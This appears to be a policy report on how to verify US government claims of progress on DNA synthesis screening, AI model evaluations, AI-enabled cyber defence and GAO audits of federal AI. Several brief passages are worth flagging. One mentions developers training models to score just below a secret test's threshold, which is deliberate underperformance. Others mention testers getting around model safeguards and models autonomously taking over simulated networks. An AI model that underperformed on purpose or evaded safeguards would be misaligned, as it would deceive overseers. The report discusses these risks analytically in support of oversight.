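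Trump's order also set out to cover research without federal funding, which accounts for an estimated 25% of the human pathogen research done in the United States, but the new policy only "encourages" screening of gene synthesis orders for that research. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) said the order also required proposals for legislation within 180 days, or by about 1 November 2025. It isn't clear whether the White House ever finished them. Members of both parties have introduced their own bills, including one by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar in January 2026, but Congress hasn't passed any.

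An implementation tracker would therefore need several rows to cover the screening part of Order 14292 fairly. The White House has replaced the framework, 15 months late. It has not extended screening to privately funded research, and the public cannot verify the legislative proposals. An official report saying only that the White House had "implemented" this part of the order would leave out most of this information.

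The 15-month delay also means that federally funded buyers will wait about a year longer than originally planned for screening of sequences as short as 50 nucleotides. The old framework would have lowered the minimum length for screening from 200 nucleotides to 50 on 13 October 2026. The new policy has the same 50-nucleotide minimum but doesn't come into full force until October 2027, though it should be easier to enforce.

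### Four claims about screening

Officials could make four claims about DNA screening, and it would be easy to mistake any of them for another.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What is public in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A framework exists | The document and the dates it applies | Both |
| Providers attest to it | Their statements, and a list of all providers to compare them with | Individual statements |
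| Providers follow it | Inspections, test orders and records | A few outside tests |
| Dangerous orders are stopped | Realistic tests across the market, and figures on what happened to flagged orders | Almost nothing |

The public can confirm that a framework exists by opening it. Attestations are nearly as easy to find, but they are self-reports and prove less than their formal wording might suggest. Molecular Assemblies' *Attestation to White House Nucleic Acid Screening Framework*, for example, is three sentences long. In it, the provider "self-attests to complying" and promises to update the statement if anything changes. The statement may well be true, but it doesn't describe how the company screens or give any test results.

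The wording of the 2024 framework made some attestations even weaker. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one duty planned for October 2026 was to "make efforts to implement a mechanism" to screen for additional dangerous sequences. A provider that tried to build such a mechanism and failed could have truthfully attested that it complied.

A count of attestations also needs to be compared with the total number of providers. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reported that only a small fraction of more than 700 known providers worldwide had publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without announcing it. Counting companies also gives one that fills a few orders a year as much weight as one that fills thousands, so the share of orders screened could be much higher than the share of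 companies that screen.

Under the new policy, the health department will keep a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A place on this list should be better evidence than an attestation because NIST will have verified the screening software. But a supplier must also check its customers properly, and verifying the software doesn't show whether it does. NIST plans to test suppliers as well as screeners, which could help fill this gap.

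To find out whether providers follow the rules, someone has to place test orders with them or inspect their records. In June 2026, researchers, national security experts and former White House officials called for screening and recordkeeping to be mandatory in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026). Without records, an inspector who arrives a year later can't tell whether a provider investigated a flagged order or ignored it.

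The hardest claim to support is that screening stops dangerous orders. A count of flagged orders is weak evidence for it, because most flags will be false alarms. In an invented example, providers receive a million orders a year, ten of them from people who intend harm. The software flags 95% of the dangerous orders and 1% of the harmless ones.

10 × 95% = 9.5 dangerous orders flagged

999,990 × 1% ≈ 10,000 harmless orders flagged

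Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct, so an official who reported 10,000 flagged orders would tell the public almost nothing about weapons. If the software improved and wrongly flagged half as many harmless orders, the total would fall by nearly half, and a careless reader might think screening had become weaker. Screening would also depend heavily on the customer check, since staff would have to find nine or ten dangerous customers among 10,000 mostly legitimate ones.

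### What tests of screening have found

In the best-known test of providers, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology placed orders with 38 companies in 2024, and 36 of the companies shipped them, according to Epstein and colleagues. The industry's screening consortium disputed what the test proved.

A shipped order is not always a failure, because a provider may flag it, check the customer and reasonably decide that the customer is legitimate. To interpret the 36 shipments, a reader would need to know how many companies never noticed the sequence and how many noticed it and approved the sale. Better software would help only the companies that never noticed it.

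The test also came before the federal funding rules were due to start, so it can't show whether they worked. It could serve as a baseline if someone placed similar orders after October 2027. If far fewer companies shipped them, that would be some of the strongest public evidence that the mandate had changed their behaviour, though publicity from the first test might explain part of the change.

More recent results on software are encouraging. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, tested four screening tools whose developers had recently patched them to better handle sequences redesigned by AI. Two reliably detected fragments as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. Horvitz concluded that the tools were effective but that developers urgently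 needed new approaches, because AI methods would keep changing.

A test like this shows what a tool can do when someone uses it. It doesn't show how many providers have installed the repaired version, or what their staff do when it flags an order. An official could therefore say that the tools had passed a demanding test, but would need other evidence to say that providers across the market were screening orders effectively.

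There has long been no agreed pass mark either. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* noted in 2019 that providers kept the details of their systems private and that official guidance set no performance standard, so it was difficult to say when a system was good enough. Mehta and Hopkins warned that without validated ways to measure what tools can detect, mandates could become "compliance exercises without substantive security value", but added that reliable methods were now emerging.

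Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, has proposed numerical targets for 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists two that a reviewer could measure: more than 80% of companies should screen both orders and customers, and 90% of providers should correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. These targets are much closer to an outcome than a count of attestations is. But the 90% could refer to all providers or only to those that screen. If it refers only to those that screen, a market that barely met both targets would have effective screening at about 72% of providers (80% × 90%). Someone with bad intentions can look for a provider among the remaining 28%, so the chance of stopping that person could be lower than 72%.

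Another of Sentinel Bio's targets is for policies and disclosures to leave a malicious buyer unsure which providers might let an order through. This limits what anyone should publish, because a table of test results by company would be as useful to a malicious buyer as to an honest reviewer. The government could instead publish totals for the whole market: how many suppliers it tested, how many orders it placed, what share of those orders the suppliers caught, and how many of the failures they had since fixed. An independent reviewer with access to the company names could confirm the totals.

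Whether NIST can produce these figures depends partly on money, because its duties under the new policy are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*, quotes the Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy, who called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but said that NIST had a great deal to do in a short time and might not get the money. An early sign of progress will be whether NIST has verified any screeners by the middle of 2027. If it hasn't, suppliers will have no verified screener to send their orders to when the rules take full effect.

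Good screening results may not last. Monrad and colleagues wrote that AI agents' abilities may make many current screening protocols inadequate without further repairs. They added that screening could one day prove less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. This warning is useful because it comes from a funder that has championed screening and has little reason to exaggerate its weaknesses. A progress report should therefore include the date and software version for every test result.

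### What can the government publish about AI models?

Screening limits what people can obtain. Governments also test whether AI models would help them. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is mainly responsible for this testing.

The Wilson Center reviewers listed three published CAISI assessments of Chinese models: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 assessment, conducted jointly with Britain's AI Security Institute, was about hacking. The reviewers thought the series showed a working evaluation programme, but they found no public record of how agencies used the results in buying AI or protecting infrastructure. They mentioned no published findings on biology. An outsider can therefore confirm from this list that the government tests models, but can learn little about whether the models have become more or less useful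 to someone making a biological weapon.

There are good reasons to keep much of this work secret. Test questions can reveal which steps in making a pathogen are hardest, and a model's correct answers could help someone carry them out. Descriptions of how testers got around a model's safeguards would help others do the same. Publishing the questions would also spoil the test, because developers could train their models on them, deliberately or by accident.

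The government can still publish a summary. The most useful number in it would be the "uplift", meaning how much better people do with the model than without it. In a hypothetical test, 80 people with little training attempt a harmless task that requires similar skills to a dangerous one. Half use only web search, and the other half use both web search and the AI model.

| | Participants | Succeeded | Rate |
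|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 40 | 4 | 10% |
| Web search and the AI model | 40 | 12 | 30% |

The uplift is 20 percentage points. If the government published only the 30%, readers couldn't tell how many of these people would have succeeded anyway. With groups this small, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, so the true uplift could be anywhere from about 3 to 37 points. A summary that left out this margin would make the test look far more precise than it was.

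A safe summary could also name the model and its version, who ran the test and when, and whether the safeguards were on. It could describe the result that testers had decided in advance would be worrying, and say whether the model reached it and whether the developer made changes and passed a second test. None of this would require revealing the test questions. Outside testers already publish some of their work. For example, Monrad and colleagues link to a report by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release.

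Publishing even a headline result could help malicious users choose a model. If the model runs only on its developer's computers, the government could delay publication until the developer has fixed the problem. Delay doesn't work for an open-weight model, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. For these models, it may be better to publish a broad rating or combined results for several models, and let Congress see the full results.

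### Gaps outside screening

An official's claim that nobody has carried out an AI-assisted biological attack is weak evidence of progress, because such attacks are rare anyway and the claim is hard to verify. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues used the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test to diagnose failures in disease-monitoring systems. They also discussed the challenges of attribution, which means working out who caused an outbreak. If doctors notice an outbreak late and investigators can't trace its source, a failed or small attack might look like an ordinary illness.

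The Belfer Center report also covers "critical gaps" in dealing with the biological risks of general-purpose AI models, along with the governance of biological data and specialised AI tools. The report came out in August 2026, so its discussion of DNA screening predates the new policy. But even a perfect screening policy would not address most of the subjects the report covers.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University made a similar point about the new policy, as 王 reported. She considers screening necessary but only one tool among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and on preparing hospitals, which would also help in a natural pandemic. Progress on these is in some ways easier to measure than progress on preventing attacks. Officials can measure how long hospital staff take to recognise an unusual infection in an unannounced exercise, or how many days pass between identifying a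 new virus and producing the first vaccine doses, and compare the results from year to year.

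## How can claims of progress on AI-enabled cyberattack be checked?

Outsiders can confirm that agencies carried out at least two tasks from Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security by issuing a directive on repairing federal software and setting up a clearinghouse for software flaws. The government has kept its test of how well AI models can hack secret, along with the terms on which it sees new models before release. AI models became much better at hacking during 2026, but there is little public evidence on whether federal systems have become harder to break into.

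### The June 2026 order, task by task

Executive Order 14409 is short enough for one person to track. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists nine tasks, but it combines three of CISA's duties in one entry and mentions the voluntary framework for early access to AI models in two entries. The order's text in the Federal Register divides more naturally into 11 tasks. The 30-day deadline fell on 2 July 2026 and the 60-day deadline on 1 August.

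| Task | Responsible body | Due | Public evidence that would show completion | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise the defence of national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems | 2 July | A dated instruction and the changes it required | Not checked |
| Prioritise the defence of military systems | Secretary of War | 2 July | The same | Not checked |
| Issue binding directives to civilian agencies | CISA | 2 July | The directive | Confirmed, 10 June |
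| Establish or expand programmes for AI-enabled defensive tools | CISA | 2 July | A named programme and its users | Not checked |
| Help agencies, states and infrastructure operators get security tools | CISA | 2 July | A list of tools and who received them | Promised in June; delivery not checked |
| Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | 2 July | A founding document, participants and results | Existence confirmed; announced 12 days late; results claimed only |
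| Determine whether grants could fund AI tools for finding flaws | OMB | 2 July | The written decision | Not checked |
| Expand hiring of security specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 1 August | New job openings and hires | Not checked |
| Develop a classified test of models' hacking skills | Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA | 1 August | Confirmation from someone cleared to see it | Secret |
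| Design a voluntary framework for early access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 1 August | The text, or confirmation from developers | Claimed only |
| Prioritise prosecuting crimes that use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | None | Cases compared with earlier years | Not checked |

A task marked "not checked" is one where someone still needs to search for the evidence, so the label isn't a sign that an agency failed. A completion rate for the whole order would mean very little until someone checks those tasks.

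Even then, some of the results could be hard to interpret. OMB only had to "determine" whether any grant programme had suitable money, so it could complete the task by deciding that none did. The number of prosecutions could rise because the Justice Department was working harder, or because there was more crime to prosecute.

### The directive on software repairs

CISA completed the clearest task early. On 10 June, CISA (2026) announced Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which requires civilian agencies to fix high-risk software flaws quickly and lets them defer low-risk ones. The day after Trump signed the order, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had promised a directive to carry it out, according to The Record's *CISA directive for AI executive order to be released this week*. The agency published it only a week later, so staff had probably started drafting before the order, and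 the order may have had little influence on the contents.

Agencies have between 3 and 60 days to fix most flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. The deadline depends on whether outsiders can reach the system, whether attackers are already using the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, and how much control they would gain. Agencies can wait to fix the least urgent flaws until the system's next major upgrade.

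The directive is public, but it is much harder to check whether agencies follow it. Agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days to start continuously identifying every system that the public can reach, according to IANS Research's *Prep for CISA’s New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026). The 180 days end on 7 December 2026, so any earlier report that agencies had implemented the whole directive would be premature. A 2021 directive required agencies to report on flaws that attackers were known to be using, but didn't penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek.

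The directive also leaves out most of the country's computers. CISA's Chris Butera told AFCEA, an association for military and government technology staff, that the agency's authority covers only civilian federal bodies. CISA can encourage the armed forces, hospitals and power companies to follow the directive, but can't order them to.

CISA also had to help others get security tools. Andersen said in June that federal partners would have access to an AI platform by the end of that week, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Keeping this promise would complete only part of the task, because the order also names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

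### The clearinghouse

The White House announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). That was 12 days after the deadline, but Trump's order only required the Treasury to "form" the clearinghouse by then, not to announce it. Officials may have formed it on time, since it was already operating at its launch, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A dated founding document would show whether they did.

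There is some evidence from outside government that Gold Eagle exists. In *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination*, WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities, confirmed that it takes part in Gold Eagle and told members how to apply. As a participant, WaterISAC isn't entirely neutral, but its confirmation is better evidence than the White House's word alone.

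The claims about results are much weaker. In its launch announcement, the White House (2026) said that companies and open-source partners had built a system to receive and patch flaws "at a speed and scale never seen before". It didn't say how many flaws had been received or patched, or give an earlier speed for comparison. It also said that Gold Eagle had begun taking in and ranking flaws, which is an activity rather than a result. The Treasury could support these claims by publishing how many reports had come in, how many described real flaws, how many of those flaws were fixed, and how long the fixes took.

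When Gold Eagle launched, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically asked for money for the initiative in the 2027 budget, and warned that collecting sensitive security data in federal systems could attract attackers.

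According to ExecutiveGov, CISA said in August that Gold Eagle would be a channel for reporting flaws alongside the agency's existing disclosure programme. The same flaw could therefore appear in both, and adding the two totals would count it twice. Gold Eagle is partly meant to stop organisations from duplicating one another's searches, so it would be useful to report how many duplicate searches it prevents.

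Geller (2026) reports in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* that outside experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide which flaws to repair first. Gold Eagle was still coordinating the search for flaws in October, according to Federal News Network's *Cyber Leaders Exchange 2026* (2026), but its continued operation doesn't show whether anyone was repairing flaws faster.

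### The secret test and the unpublished framework

On Monday 3 August, an unnamed White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline", which was the previous Saturday. The White House wouldn't say what the framework contained or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

The next day, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies met officials in Washington to review the "current draft", according to Forlini (2026) in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Forlini couldn't tell whether that draft was final. Both accounts could be accurate, because Trump had told agencies to "design" a framework with developers, and officials can finish a design and still revise it. The White House still hadn't published the framework as of 10 September,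 according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Trump's order classified the test of hacking skills but not the framework. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Secrecy is easier to defend for the test than for the framework, because a developer who knew the test's details could train a model to score just below the level that brings government attention. The framework is supposed to cover topics including confidentiality and how to choose the "trusted partners" who get early access. Publishing most of that seems less likely to help an attacker, and officials could remove any passages that would. It wasn't even clear whether foreign governments could be trusted partners, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

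The secrecy also prevents outsiders from working out how many developers cooperate. Developers can refuse to give early access, but they can't opt out of the NSA's testing (Breaking Defense, 2026). The qualifying score for early access is secret, so the public doesn't know how many models qualify. If officials announced that they had seen five models early, those could be all the qualifying models or a small minority. The government could publish how many models qualified and how many it saw early without revealing the test or the qualifying score.

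Some reviews of models took place before agencies finished the framework in August, so those reviews can't count as its results. Officials worked with OpenAI before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to a cyber model, as Forlini reported.

Trump told agencies to "develop and maintain" the test, so officials should say in later reports when they last updated it.

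CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, may also have paused its public reports on model reviews. Administration officials told it in June to pause the reports while agencies carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

### Why counts of flaws mislead

If officials publish figures on Gold Eagle, the number of flaws found will be the easiest to produce and one of the least useful. AI has made it much cheaper to search software for flaws, so the count can rise quickly even if the software is no worse and nobody is any safer.

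Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws. At that rate, a programme that found 10,000 flaws at random would find about 140 that attackers would use. A programme that found only 500 could do more good if it concentrated on the flaws attackers were likely to use.

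After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real and report it to the software's maintainers, the people who look after the code. The maintainers then write and release a repair, called a patch, which every organisation that uses the software has to install. Different people could report success at different stages of this process.

| Date | What happens | What someone could truthfully report |
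|---|---|---|
| 1 March | A company's AI tool finds a flaw and its staff confirm it | "We found a serious flaw" |
| 3 March | The company tells the maintainers | "We reported it within two days" |
| 10 April | The maintainers release a patch | "We fixed it in 38 days" |
| 24 April | An agency patches 95 of its 100 affected servers | "We patched 95% within two weeks" |
| 1 September | The agency finds and patches the last five | "The flaw is closed" |

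All five statements are true, but attackers could have used the flaw for 184 days after the company found it, and perhaps for years before that. The danger may even have risen in April, because attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes, then use that flaw against computers that don't have the patch yet.

Closing the flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it. For the most urgent flaws, CISA's guidance is that agencies should preserve evidence before patching, look for signs of a break-in and write up the findings within 72 hours, according to Inside Privacy. A careful progress report would therefore include how many systems were vulnerable, how many the agency patched, and how many it checked for intruders.

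### What Anthropic's ledger shows

Anthropic keeps a public ledger of security flaws its AI has found. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck reviewed it and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). These company data don't measure any government mandate, but Gold Eagle is likely to have a similar gap between flaws reported and flaws fixed.

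The project can look successful or unsuccessful depending on whether one cites its more than 5,000 reports or the roughly 4% of flaws that were fixed. Neither figure shows how many computers still run the vulnerable software. Judging the project by the 4% could also be too harsh, since some reports may have been only days old, and maintainers could have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger.

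A fairer measure would follow flaws reported at about the same time. For example, Anthropic could publish the share of flaws it reported in June that maintainers fixed within 90 days. A surge of new reports in November wouldn't affect that figure.

The ledger can't yet provide a median time to repair, the time by which maintainers have fixed half of the flaws, because they have fixed far fewer than half. An average over only the 217 fixed flaws would probably be much too low.

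Anthropic could reasonably reply that maintainers, not the company that finds the flaws, set the pace of repair. Many maintainers of open-source software are volunteers. Suppose a small team can deal with 10 reports a week and an AI tool sends it 50. The backlog grows by 40 a week. Doubling the number of reports wouldn't produce any more repairs, and it might slow the team down because somebody has to read them all.

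If maintainers are the bottleneck, that is a good defence against the charge that the finder did nothing useful, but it also makes the number of flaws found a worse measure of progress. The useful contribution is then to help maintainers by removing duplicates, identifying the most dangerous flaws, and sending a tested patch with each report.

The defence works less well for Gold Eagle, because Trump's order made it responsible for coordinating repairs and distributing patches as well as finding flaws. Gold Eagle still can't make a company fix anything. A fair test would compare how quickly maintainers repair the flaws that Gold Eagle ranks as urgent with how quickly they repair similar flaws they learn about in other ways.

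### Measures that would be more useful

CISA could publish the median time to repair flaws on federal systems, with separate figures for flaws that agencies must fix in three days and those that can wait longer. A single median could improve only because agencies had fixed many easy, unimportant flaws. The total number of unrepaired flaws would also be misleading, because the June directive lets agencies put off low-risk repairs, so an agency's backlog could grow even if it complied fully.

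The share of known exploited flaws still open is probably a better measure. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, so this measure ignores most of the flaws that nobody exploits. It should count vulnerable devices as well as flaws, because an agency that has dealt with 98 out of 100 flaws could still have 3,000 laptops affected by the other two. The catalogue can't include flaws that only attackers know about, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was safe.

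CISA already has a dashboard that could supply both measures, but its data have been unreliable. IANS Research warned that the dashboard depended on agencies to update it, and that many had blocked the internet addresses CISA uses to scan their systems. The June directive requires agencies to automate their reports and unblock the addresses, which should improve the data. But CISA will then see flaws it previously missed, so a baseline from before the change would be misleading.

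GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) examined the monitoring programme behind the dashboard and surveyed 23 large civilian agencies. GAO made four recommendations to DHS and CISA, including one for more guidance on protecting networks and data. The public catalogue of software flaws also has problems. When CISA published a plan to improve it in September 2026, experts complained that the agency hadn't released its baseline figures or addressed how records identify software (Starks, 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). If a record doesn't clearly identify the affected software, an agency may not realise it has the flaw.

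Unannounced attack exercises don't depend on these records, because testers try to break in. The results should show how often they succeed and whether the agency can force them out.

Break-ins are outcomes too, but a few can't show whether the order worked. Bracken (2026) reported in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that an intruder got into part of the systems of the Treasury's financial crimes bureau in late November 2026, and that the CIA and FBI had also suffered recent breaches. The Treasury also houses the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, but the breach there doesn't establish that the clearinghouse failed. Gold Eagle could have prevented it only if the cause was a software flaw that someone could have found, and Bracken didn't report how the intruder got in or whether AI was involved.

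Officials' assurances are also weak evidence. At a congressional hearing on 1 December, the chairman of the National Credit Union Administration said its cyber audits had "gone well", and a Federal Reserve official described the central bank as "vigilant". A member of Congress could have asked how many of the testers' last ten attempts to break in had succeeded.

### How fast the threat is growing

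Defences may improve and still fall behind attackers. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, found in 2026 that the length of the cyber tasks AI can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, was doubling about every five months. At that rate, that length would more than double in the 180 days that agencies have to carry out the slowest part of CISA's directive.

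The institute's network tests suggest that progress has been at least that dramatic. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended test network. In December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that these two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded.

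The tests made the attack easier in some ways. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The results therefore don't show how often such an attack would succeed against a federal agency whose staff were monitoring its network. But the network was hardened and had no deliberately planted way in, so the tests were more realistic than a puzzle with a known solution.

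The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. Such a low price could encourage more attacks, but it could also help defenders. At that price, running the model against copies of 200 agency networks would cost about $34,000 in model fees. Agencies would still have to pay people to build the copies, supervise the tests and repair what the model found, and a real network might take longer to break into. Even so, the low fees make it harder to argue that frequent testing is too expensive.

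Agencies would need to repeat such tests with both an old model and the newest one. Suppose an older model's success rate fell from 40% to 20% over a year, while the newest model at the end of the year succeeded 50% of the time. The agency would have improved its defences but would still be easier to break into than a year earlier, so publishing only one of the results would mislead readers.

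## Who can verify a report, and what are they allowed to see?

Anyone can check whether an agency has published a document. To check most other claims, someone has to read the agency's files, question its staff or test its systems. In the United States, GAO, inspectors general and congressional committees can do much of this, and some of them can examine secret work. But their reviews often take more than a year and depend heavily on what agencies tell them.

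### Five ways to check a claim

Suppose a department reports that it has listed all its AI systems and tested the risky ones. A reader could accept the claim, look for the list and the test results on the department's website, request unpublished records, wait for an audit, or ask an independent expert to test the systems. The table ranks these methods from weakest to strongest, with rough estimates of cost and delay.

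| Method | Cost | Delay | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Almost nothing for the reader | None | What the agency says it did | Anything the agency leaves out or gets wrong |
| Public documents | Hours to weeks of a researcher's time | Days to months | Missing publications, late dates and contradictions | Unpublished work |
| Records request | Small fees, plus lawyers if the agency refuses | Weeks to years | Drafts, dates and unpublished test results | Records that the agency withholds or never made |
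| Audit with access to files and staff | A professional team | Often 10 to 20 months | Unsupported claims and the reasons for failures | Facts that nobody recorded, and later changes |
| Direct technical test | A few hundred dollars to weeks of specialists' time | Days to months | Whether a system or a defence works | Missed deadlines, and attacks that nobody tried |

The ranking reflects how hard it would be for an agency to mislead the person checking, but a weaker method can be better for checking a particular claim. A tester might show that a department's chatbot reveals private data, but couldn't show whether staff had assessed the risks before switching it on, as a dated risk assessment could.

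Anyone can request federal records under the Freedom of Information Act. Agencies normally have 20 working days to respond, but complicated requests can take years. Agencies can withhold classified information, trade secrets and some internal discussions. The National Security Council, which coordinates much of the White House's security work, is not subject to the act. A request is still useful when an agency says it has finished an unpublished plan, because officials must either produce the plan, give a legal reason for withholding it, or say they can't find it.

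### How GAO carries out an audit

GAO usually starts an audit because a law requires it or members of Congress request it, though it can also start one on its own. A Democratic and a Republican senator requested *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), GAO's audit of how agencies buy AI, so its findings are harder to dismiss as partisan.

The auditors then choose their criteria, the rules they will judge the agency against. For an audit of federal AI published in December 2023, GAO took 18 requirements from one law, two executive orders and a budget office memorandum. Six applied to agencies with government-wide duties and 12 to individual agencies' own use of AI.

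Federal auditing standards require "sufficient, appropriate evidence", meaning enough evidence that is relevant and reliable. Auditors generally give more weight to what they inspect themselves than to what they hear, so an official's assurance counts for less than a dated plan.

In the 2023 audit, GAO rated a requirement "not implemented" if the agency gave no evidence of having met any part of it. Stanford's researchers worked from public sources, so they could only have called the same requirement unverifiable. GAO's stricter label is fair because its auditors had asked the agency for proof.

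GAO sends the agency a draft before publishing and prints the agency's reply in the report. In its reply to one draft, the Department of Veterans Affairs showed that the rules allowed it to list some research projects that GAO had criticised it for including, and GAO corrected the report. But when DHS said it had updated its list of AI uses in July 2023, GAO gave it no credit because DHS had sent no evidence. DHS sent the list the following March, and GAO found that it still had gaps.

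GAO can recommend changes but can't order them. The head of the agency has 180 days to tell Congress and GAO what the agency will do. GAO keeps each recommendation open until the agency proves it has acted or GAO decides the recommendation no longer makes sense.

### What GAO found in the lists of AI uses

The 2023 audit covered 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them had reported a total of 1,241 current and planned uses of AI to the budget office. They had made 888 of these public, and the other 353 were sensitive or not marked for release. Only five agencies had provided complete information for every use.

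| Problem | Agencies | Entries affected |
|---|---|---|
| Required information missing | 13 | 346 had no stage of development |
| Stage of development not on the official list | 9 | 151 |
| Research projects that the rules excluded | 9 | 277 |
| Uses that turned out not to be AI | 2 | At least 15 |
| Duplicates | 4 | At least 8 |

Some of these errors were minor. Veterans Affairs described the stage of one medical system as "FDA approved", which wasn't an official option but may have been more informative than the options were. But about 40% of all entries gave no stage or one that wasn't on the official list, so readers often couldn't tell whether a system was in use or only planned. Research projects that the government's own rules excluded made up 22% of the total, so the headline figure of about 1,200 uses was too high.

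The lists could also have omitted systems. GAO checked them against the rules for making the lists, which would reveal a blank field or a duplicate but not a missing system. Agencies also had difficulty detecting systems that their own staff hadn't reported. NASA told GAO that it relied on the people working with AI "to report faithfully on their activities".

GAO found that ten of the 23 agencies had met every requirement that applied to them. But five of those ten, including Veterans Affairs and the State Department, were also among the 15 with flawed lists, because an agency could meet the requirement to prepare a list even if the list was inaccurate.

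The Small Business Administration, another of the ten, had told GAO that it had no AI uses to list. In May 2026, GAO reported that the agency had not consistently published the required annual list. It published none from 2021 to 2024 and released its first in March 2026, with seven uses, according to MeriTalk. Officials said these were still in early development, so the agency may have been right in 2023 that it had nothing to list. The 2023 rating was based on the agency's own statement, so it couldn't show whether that statement was true.

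Auditors can see much more than the public. In June 2025 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had 126 active AI uses on its internal list, but GAO found that 65 were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication. The public could therefore have seen at most 61, or 48%. GAO reported in March 2026 that even the internal list left out some of the IRS's AI uses.

These gaps make trends hard to interpret. Agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024, but some of that increase could have come from better lists of AI uses.

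### What happened to the 35 recommendations

Of the 19 agencies that received recommendations from the 2023 audit, ten agreed, three agreed in part, and four took no position. The president's budget office and the White House science office each disagreed with one recommendation. In April 2026, GAO's online list showed four of the 35 recommendations as carried out, the same number as in July 2025. The 31 still open included all 15 recommendations to correct the lists of AI uses.

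An agency may have made progress on a recommendation still marked "open", since the notes beside each recommendation date from 2024 and agencies may have improved their lists since then. In at least one case, though, GAO checked again and found little change. Veterans Affairs sent a newer list in June 2024, but it still lacked required information, and GAO later told a congressional subcommittee that the department hadn't carried out the recommendation.

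One of the four closed recommendations also needs to be re-examined. GAO had asked the budget office to publish a schedule for its AI guidance. The office replied that Biden's October 2023 order already contained its tasks and deadlines, and in July 2024 GAO agreed and closed the recommendation. Trump revoked that order six months later, but in September 2025 GAO still counted the recommendation as implemented.

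At the other extreme, GAO's list still had an open recommendation for the US Agency for International Development, which the Trump administration largely shut down in 2025, so probably nobody there will correct the list. Judging how well agencies respond to auditors therefore requires looking at the individual recommendations as well as the total.

### What auditors can learn from contracts

An agency can forget to list an AI system it bought, but there should still be a contract. For the 2026 acquisitions audit, GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four agencies, along with 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025. The auditors also interviewed the officials responsible and checked some of their statements against written policies.

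This combination produced details that a list would not contain. The Department of Veterans Affairs tried software that looked for signs of suicidal thoughts in veterans' survey responses, then retired it in January 2023 because it didn't improve enough on existing tools to justify the cost. Officials kept no record of what they learned, although the department had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

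The audit also shows how much auditors depend on agencies to find purchases to review. GAO chose most of the civilian purchases from public lists and news reports, but one agency's leaders pointed out a recent system missing from its public list. The Defense Department doesn't have to publish a list, but officials helped the auditors review a classified one with more than 200 AI activities.

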